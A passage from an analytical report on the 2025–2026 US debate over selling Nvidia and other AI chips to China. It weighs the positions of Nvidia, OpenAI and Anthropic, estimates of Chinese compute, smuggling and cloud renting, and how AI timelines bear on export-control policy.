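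Windows Central also overstates how similar Altman's view is to Huang's. Huang says that a ban backfires because it strengthens Huawei. Altman said only that a ban might fail to hold, and he did not call for selling anything. He said he would love an easy solution but that his instinct was "That's hard". His reasons could even support stricter controls. The government could respond to new fabs by restricting chipmaking equipment, as the MATCH Act would, and to smuggling by tracking the chips, as the Chip Security Act would.

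He also said that China could probably build inference capacity faster than the United States. Buntz links this to electricity. Experts interviewed by Fortune said China's grid keeps 80% to 100% more capacity than it needs. In the United States, a typical power project completed in 2023 had applied for its grid connection nearly five years earlier. Cheap power lets Chinese companies run less efficient chips in larger numbers, but it doesn't help if they can't get enough chips, which was Anthropic's point about the H20.

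On models, Altman's reasoning was closer to Huang's. OpenAI had just released two open-weight models, and he said that otherwise the world would have built mostly on Chinese ones. Huang describes the same contest for developers, but Altman's answer was to give American software away to everyone, which does not require selling chips to China.

OpenAI said less about China in its later statements. In October 2025 it asked the White House to loosen some export rules for AI safety testing, Stan reports. Export rules cover technical information as well as goods, so the request need not affect chip sales. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Asks US to Expand Chips Tax Credit to AI Data Centers* (2025) describes a letter that may have included this request. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, sent the letter to the White House science office late that month. He wanted Congress to extend a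 35% tax credit to data centres, AI servers and grid equipment. OpenAI's June 2026 proposal for a federal AI framework had one line on the export rules, a call to "strengthen export controls", and did not mention China.

A month later OpenAI signed an open letter with Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta against "premature restrictions" on open-weight models, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta*. The letter was about models, so it is weak evidence that OpenAI's position on chips had changed. OpenAI was also still a member of ITI, the trade group that Anthropic left in September over the chip bills.

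On 20 October 2026 Politico reported that OpenAI had stopped pushing for strict limits, citing congressional aides and lobbyists who knew the company's position. Supporters of the chip bills had been counting on OpenAI's help. "Silence is doing Nvidia's work for it," one aide said. A lobbyist gave a political explanation: "There is no appetite to challenge the president at this moment." The sources had reason to complain in public because they wanted OpenAI back, but their account is consistent with the single line in the June framework.

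Some OpenAI staff were unsure of the company's policy. Noam Brown, a senior research scientist, posted a news story about OpenAI's changing stance in an internal Slack channel and asked, "What is our policy on chip exports?" Policy leaders replied in the channel, according to The Information's *How Nvidia Uses Its Soft Power to Influence Customers and Shape Policy*.

The silence seems to have ended within weeks. *OpenAI unterstützt Kongress-Initiative gegen Chip-Exporte nach China* (Seyfferth, 2026), published on 13 November, relays a Bloomberg report that OpenAI was backing a push in Congress against China's access to AI chips. The politics in Washington had changed a great deal since October. Huang had confirmed a relationship with a person whom US intelligence suspects of working for China. A spokesman for Americans for Responsible Innovation, which favours the bills, told Reuters that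 siding with Nvidia against Congress would now hurt the White House. OpenAI could support the bills with much less political risk than a month before.

### Musk, Hassabis, Meta and Microsoft

On 5 November 2026, during an Oval Office argument over whether to restrict companies suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, Trump telephoned Elon Musk, whose xAI develops the Grok models. Caputo and Curi report that Musk sided with the officials who wanted the restrictions, while Lutnick warned that they would "start a trade war with China". Trump approved the restrictions, as he had in May and August, but the Commerce Department had still not imposed them six days later. Musk's support shows that he opposes diversion, but he could still favor licensed sales, so it does not show his view of the H200.

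The other leaders' best-known statements are also about issues related to chip sales rather than the sales themselves. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, told CNBC in January 2026 that Chinese models might be only months behind Western ones. Microsoft went further by supporting the GAIN AI Act in 2025, though it stood to benefit from the bill as a buyer of chips. In July 2026 Microsoft and Meta joined Nvidia and more than 20 other technology companies in a letter asking the government to avoid broad restrictions on open-weight models, according to *Nvidia, Microsoft urge US to avoid broad restrictions on open AI models* (Miller, 2026). A company can support both open models and tight chip controls, so the letter doesn't show that Microsoft or Meta agrees with Nvidia about sales to China.

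### What the money explains

Each side accuses the other of arguing from self-interest, and each has a point. Nvidia's sales so far have been tiny by its standards, but it wants access to the market that Huang values at $50 billion a year, and it wants Chinese developers to keep using CUDA. Keeping them on CUDA is also the core of its national-security argument. Nvidia would make that argument whether or not it was true, so it is hard to judge the company's sincerity from what it says.

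The labs also have a commercial interest in the debate. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, points out that the big American labs are warning about AI while cheaper open-weight rivals from China threaten their business. A chip shortage in China would help any lab that competes with those models. But this interest alone cannot explain the labs' positions, since OpenAI and Anthropic both compete with the Chinese models and only Anthropic campaigned steadily for controls.

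Nvidia has invested in both Anthropic and OpenAI. In November 2025 it agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic. Two months later, at Davos, Amodei attacked the H200 sales, and Anthropic then backed the chip bills that Nvidia was fighting. In February 2026 Nvidia completed a $30 billion investment in OpenAI. That August it agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion for the first phase of an Ohio data centre that OpenAI will lease and Nvidia alone will supply with chips, according to Stan.

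The comparison shows that an Nvidia investment does not by itself stop a lab from opposing Nvidia. But with only two companies that differ in several ways, it cannot show whether the money affected OpenAI. Nvidia's investment in OpenAI was at least three times as large as its investment in Anthropic, and the guarantee came on top of it. Anthropic does much of its computing on chips from Google and Amazon, so it has less to fear from a quarrel with Nvidia. Anthropic had also already clashed openly with the White House, while OpenAI had closer relations to protect.

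The order of events at OpenAI is more informative. Altman voiced his doubts in August 2025, when Nvidia had only a small stake in the company, so the large investment cannot have caused them. But OpenAI was already a major buyer of Nvidia's chips and may not have wanted to offend its supplier. OpenAI's vaguer language in June 2026 and the silence Politico reported both came after the $30 billion deal, which fits the suspicion that money influenced its position. But if Bloomberg's November report is right, OpenAI returned to supporting controls while the investment and the guarantee were still in place. The lobbyist's explanation, that OpenAI did not want to challenge the president, fits that reversal better. The two explanations overlap, though, because opposing Nvidia was politically risky mainly while Huang had influence with Trump.

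## Where the two sides part, and what the evidence shows

Examining each side's motives can't settle the argument, but events can test parts of it. Nvidia and its critics disagree about how much compute the chips would give China, whether sales keep Chinese developers on American technology, and whether the United States can enforce its export controls. The question of how soon very powerful AI will arrive underlies all three disagreements.

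### What the chips would add

Anthropic expects American chips to add to China's compute, while Huang expects China to fill any gap itself. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) argued that the important question is how many H200-class chips the United States sells, a few hundred thousand or several million.

The most detailed public estimate comes from *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), which the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, published just before Trump approved H200 sales to China. It compares the compute each country would gain from chips made in 2026. With no exports and no smuggling, the United States would gain 21 to 49 times as much as China. Unlimited H200 sales would cut that ratio to between 1.2 and 6.7. The ranges are wide because the result depends on how much China buys and on whether American labs learn to use Blackwell's 4-bit arithmetic.

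The estimate assumes that Chinese companies would spend as much on H200s as they would have on Blackwell chips, and get about 70% as much processing power per dollar. It allows for up to $15 billion in Chinese subsidies and some continued smuggling of Blackwells. On these assumptions, a Chinese lab could match an American training cluster by spending about 50% more. An earlier Institute for Progress study of the B30A found that sales of that chip would shrink a 31-fold American lead to less than fourfold. In its most extreme scenario, in which other American firms also sold comparable chips, China led by a factor of 1.1.

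Both studies describe what China could gain if its companies bought freely. The institute expected them to buy many H200s because China had no rival chip and had not restricted the H200, but Beijing then restricted it.

Two forecasts of China's own chip output give similar results for 2026. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire deliberately used generous production figures for Huawei of 2 million chips in 2026 and 4 million in 2027. Even so, Huawei's total compute came to only 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Epoch AI later estimated that Huawei would make 1.5 million chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Adjusted for each chip's processing power, that is equivalent to 880,000 H100s for Huawei and 23 million for Nvidia, which puts Huawei's total at just under 4% of Nvidia's.

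The approved chips amount to at least 879,000 H100 equivalents, almost exactly Huawei's estimated output for all of 2026. The figure of more than 879,000 approved chips comes from the BIS records in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026). An H200 has the same processing power as an H100, so it counts as one. AMD's MI325X is somewhat more powerful, so counting it as one too makes the total a minimum.

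Far fewer chips reached Chinese buyers. Nvidia's licensed sales to China were $2.4 billion in the quarter to October and less than $890 million in the previous quarter. Epoch prices a B300 at roughly $40,000. Combined with the Institute for Progress' 70% figure, that implies about $25,000 for an H200. At that price, Nvidia sold perhaps 95,000 to 130,000 chips.

| Chips, each counted as one H100 | Number | Share of Huawei's 2026 output |
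|---|---|---|
| Requested in licence applications | 3.4 million | about 390% |
| Approved | 879,000 | about 100% |
| Reportedly held in Hong Kong | 600,000 | about 70% |
| Sold by Nvidia (estimate from revenue) | 95,000–130,000 | about 11–15% |

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates the country's installed compute at roughly 2.8 million H100 equivalents, but claims to be right only within an order of magnitude. The approved chips would have added about 31% to that total, and the chips Nvidia sold added less than 5%.

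These comparisons overstate the performance of Huawei's chips. Huawei's 910C has about three-quarters of an H100's processing power on paper, but DeepSeek's researchers found that it performs only 60% as well, according to McGuire. The comparisons also understate China's total output because they leave out AI chips designed by Cambricon, Alibaba and other Chinese companies.

Whether American chips would replace Huawei's depends on what limits Huawei's production. The current limit is a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI chip's processors. Epoch estimates that only about 240,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips in 2026 use Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory. Another 750,000 use a slower type of memory. Most of the rest depend on foreign memory that Chinese firms stockpiled before the United States restricted it in December 2024, and Epoch expects that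 stock to run out in 2026. A company that can sell every chip it makes will not make fewer because its customers also buy from Nvidia, so the evidence currently favors Anthropic on this point. If Huawei had unsold chips while Nvidia was selling freely, that would be good evidence for Huang.

### Dependence on Nvidia and the rise of Huawei

Huang and Lutnick predicted that Chinese developers would stay with American chips if they could buy good ones. That prediction has hardly been tested, because the Chinese government kept most of the chips out.

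When Washington allowed the H20 again in July 2025, Chinese authorities told companies not to buy it, citing security concerns. Brookings' *Ball game's over* (2026) offers several deeper reasons for how they treated both the H20 and the H200. One is that China is willing to accept worse products for a while to build an industry. It kept Visa and Mastercard out of domestic payments for years while its own network, UnionPay, caught up, although merchants had less reliable service in the meantime. Another is distrust, since Washington's reversals over the H20 gave Beijing reason to expect the same with the H200. Brookings adds that Chinese officials think domestic chips are good enough and care more about spreading AI through the economy than about having the best model.

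McGuire, by contrast, thought the H20 refusal was almost certainly a negotiating tactic to get a better chip. The H200 approval soon afterwards is consistent with that view. But Beijing then held back the H200 too, and by mid-May 2026 Chinese companies had bought none. Beijing may have been holding out for Blackwell, but since it turned down two offers in a row, it probably means much of what it says about self-reliance.

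Chinese opinion was divided. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Acceleration or Autonomy?* describes a "buy" camp, which argued that Chinese AI would fall well behind without the most advanced chips. The Chinese newspaper Securities Times reported that heavy training work still favoured the H100 and H200. Demand for compute was also growing, which is the most likely reason Beijing let some chips through. In mid-July Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, said H200 deliveries had begun in very small numbers, according to Caixin's *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026). Later reports described about 10,000 chips each for several large internet companies. This looks like a ration, enough to relieve the shortage but too small to let Huawei's customers switch to Nvidia.

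Nvidia's halt in November is limited evidence because Kress gave no reason for it. Caixin observed that Nvidia's new management was markedly more cautious about China after Huang left. If that caution caused the halt, it is not evidence about Chinese demand. If the blocked imports caused it, Washington can no longer keep China dependent just by issuing licences. Huang's return helps to separate the two explanations, since a quick resumption would suggest that the interim management caused the halt, while continued silence would suggest that Beijing did.

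DeepSeek's experience with Huawei's Ascend chips supports both sides' arguments. According to Epoch, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend with help from Huawei's engineers, but could not complete a training run and went back to Nvidia. Its later V4 model, which Brookings calls close to the frontier, is optimised to run on Ascend, an example of the loss of developers that Huang warned about. Dossier's *How The Biden Administration Built China's AI Industry*, a newsletter article hostile to the controls, says that DeepSeek worked with Huawei's engineers before V4's launch and reportedly did not give Nvidia and AMD the same early access.

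However, running a model on Ascend chips is much easier than training one on them, and V4's optimisation does not show which chips DeepSeek used for training. Better evidence on training comes from Zhipu, another Chinese developer, which built its GLM-5 model with Ascend chips. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* likewise found that Chinese chips already run popular models and are beginning to train them. Epoch thinks this could start a feedback loop in which Chinese labs expose faults in Huawei's software and Huawei fixes them. For now, it judges the software to be years behind CUDA, and Chinese labs still choose Nvidia when they can.

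Extra orders after the H20 ban in April 2025 cannot explain most of the growth in Huawei's output that year. Output rose from a reported 200,000 chips in 2024 to an estimated 800,000 in 2025, but much of the 2025 production used processors from TSMC and memory from South Korea that Huawei had obtained earlier. The timing does fit Huang's argument that the ban sped Huawei up. In 2024, when H20 sales were legal, about a million Nvidia chips went to China, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*.

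Huawei's own investment also predates the ban. In CFR's *The Future of U.S. Chip Controls in the Global Tech Race*, a December 2025 briefing, Jessica Brandt said that neither selling nor renting chips would stop China's drive for self-sufficiency, because Beijing had chosen it for strategic reasons. Huang also warned that a protected Huawei would win markets abroad, but this had not happened by December 2025. McGuire found no large AI data centre outside China that a Chinese company owned and ran. Huawei can hardly sell large numbers of chips abroad while its customers in China are short of them.

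Huang was right that bans push Chinese developers towards Huawei, but this does not mean that sales would now pull them back. In its latest annual filing, as quoted by Dossier, Nvidia describes itself as "effectively foreclosed" from China's data-centre market. A fair test would require Beijing to lift its limits for a year or two so that Chinese developers could choose for themselves.

### Smuggling, rented chips and enforcement

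The largest known breach of the controls was TSMC's production of processor dies for Huawei through a Chinese proxy company. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) reports that TSMC made about 3 million dies and estimates their combined power at about 1 million H100s. That is more than all the chips that BIS approved by May 2026. Estimates of smuggled chips typically ran to tens of thousands.

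On 3 December 2026, Huang told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). It was the first time he had acknowledged smuggling to China, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). He maintained that Nvidia had complied with the rules and had not knowingly diverted anything.

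Much of the hearing concerned Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer. AP's *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports Huang's statement that Nvidia was investigating whether Megaspeed or its affiliates had smuggled chips and had found no proof. The Justice Department is investigating too. But some attempts to inspect the shipments had failed, so the lack of proof does not clear Megaspeed or its affiliates. Huang had also not disclosed a relationship with a former Megaspeed executive, which makes Nvidia's own checks harder to trust. Mast's committee says that the licence records include requests by Nvidia to sell through "possible chip-smuggling fronts". This allegation suggests that legal sales and smuggling may share some middlemen.

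Renting chips is probably a bigger gap in export controls than smuggling them. Export rules apply when a chip crosses a border, which doesn't happen when a company in China uses a chip in Malaysia over the internet. Brookings cites reports that data centres in Singapore and Malaysia bought American chips without a licence and leased them to ByteDance and Alibaba. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, calculated that renting even a modest share of American cloud capacity could be raising China's compute by more than 60%. This figure is a scenario, since nobody has published a count of what Chinese companies rent. The Institute for Progress noted in December 2025 that DeepSeek had cloud access to Blackwells, which it could not buy.

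The government closed the gap in stages. By June 2026 the Commerce Department had announced that it would require a licence for chips going to "entities headquartered in China", even where their facilities were in other countries. The wording covered a Chinese company buying through an overseas subsidiary, but not a Malaysian-owned data centre with Chinese tenants. The November restrictions on renting targeted such tenants, and Nvidia's tracking requirement for foreign cloud companies followed. Some critics of the H200 decision had seen renting as less harmful than selling. Brandt pointed out that an American supplier can cut off a tenant at any time and renegotiate at every renewal, but can do neither after selling a chip.

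People disagree about what this leakage shows because they compare the controls with different alternatives. Some compare them with a perfect ban and conclude that they leak too much, and that each new rule burdens countries that are not the target. Brookings argues that extending controls to third countries would achieve little beyond isolating American firms, and that the reported evasion is too small to show real Chinese dependence. Altman's doubts about workarounds fit this view. Others compare the controls with open sales and conclude that they work. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the Institute for Progress estimated that China would buy more than 2 million chips in a year if it could. Smugglers have moved a small fraction of that number.

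Republican leaders in the House take the second view. Mast and Rick Crawford, who chairs the House Intelligence Committee, listed smuggling and remote access among the ways China was trying to "cheat and steal" and called for closing the loopholes in the committee's *Chairmen Crawford Mast Statement on Joint Briefing on Tech Competition with China* (2026). Tim Scott drew the same conclusion at Huang's hearing. Elizabeth Warren blamed the government as well, asking why it had let Huang put national security at risk, according to Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026).

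The evidence on smuggling supports enforcement, since losing tens of thousands of chips does not cancel the effect of withholding millions. The evidence on renting does not yet support either side. The controls were failing badly until November if King's 60% figure is roughly correct, but not if Brookings is right. Customer records from cloud companies in South-East Asia would settle the question, and the location tracking in the Chip Security Act would partly settle it.

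### How soon very powerful AI arrives

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, called the H200 approval "nuts". In a January 2026 Foreign Affairs article, he and Tal Feldman argued that the right chip policy depends largely on whether AI is accelerating towards superintelligence (AI far better than humans at all mental tasks) or is about to level off. If it is accelerating, they wrote, the United States should tighten controls as far as it can enforce them.

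Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (February 2026) accepts that framing but reaches the opposite policy conclusion. The commentary argues that a chip blockade made sense if a delay of a few years would let American firms reach superintelligence first and gain a permanent advantage. But it also argues that scaling had "hit a wall" and that models were becoming interchangeable products that compete on price, with Chinese ones good enough for most uses. In that case, export controls give up the world's largest chip market to protect a lead that few customers notice.

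AI progress sped up over the rest of 2026 instead of reaching a plateau, so the main premise of the February piece no longer holds. Its conclusion could still be right, because fast progress does not prove that superintelligence is near. Brookings' June commentary also makes a case that does not depend on a plateau. By some estimates, Chinese models cost a sixth as much per token as American ones, and a factory or a bank may not care that its model is a few months old.

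The value of a lead of months depends on how fast AI improves. If, for illustration, the ability of the best models doubles every year, a six-month lead makes the leader's model about 1.4 times as capable as the follower's. If AI begins to do most AI research and the doubling time falls to two months, the same lead makes it eight times as capable. Mast made this point in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast Delivers Opening Remarks at Hearing* (2026), saying that because AI improves other AI, "the further you get ahead, the further you get ahead."

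Chinese models are only months behind American ones, which is awkward for supporters of controls because the gap in chip output suggests a longer lag. McGuire says that the compute behind a frontier training run has grown about 4.2-fold a year. At that rate, Nvidia's roughly 25-fold advantage over Huawei in yearly output equals more than two years of growth, whereas a six-month lag corresponds to about a twofold shortage. The lag is shorter partly because Chinese labs have not had to rely on Huawei's output alone. They also have older Nvidia chips and rent others, and some train on the outputs of American models. Training the released model also takes only part of a lab's compute. OpenAI used most of its 2024 compute for research, according to the Carnegie Endowment, so a compute gap may show up first in the number of experiments a lab can run and users it can serve. A sceptic can fairly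 reply that a shortage with so many ways round it matters less than Anthropic thinks.

The argument for controls could hold even if Amodei's forecast of 2026 or 2027 is wrong. Epoch expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030. Even on optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory production, Huawei's output in 2030 would be 12% to 18% of what Epoch expects Nvidia to produce in 2028. LogicFolding, a technique for stacking processor layers, is Huawei's best hope of catching up, but it will not reach the company's AI chips before 2030. Controls could therefore still constrain China if the decisive systems arrive around the end of the decade, though perhaps not if they arrive well into the 2030s.

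Huawei's stock of foreign memory is due to run out, and the government is trying to stop the renting. If Chinese labs depend on those sources, they should fall further behind by 2028. If they are still only months behind then, compute was a weaker constraint than Anthropic believed.
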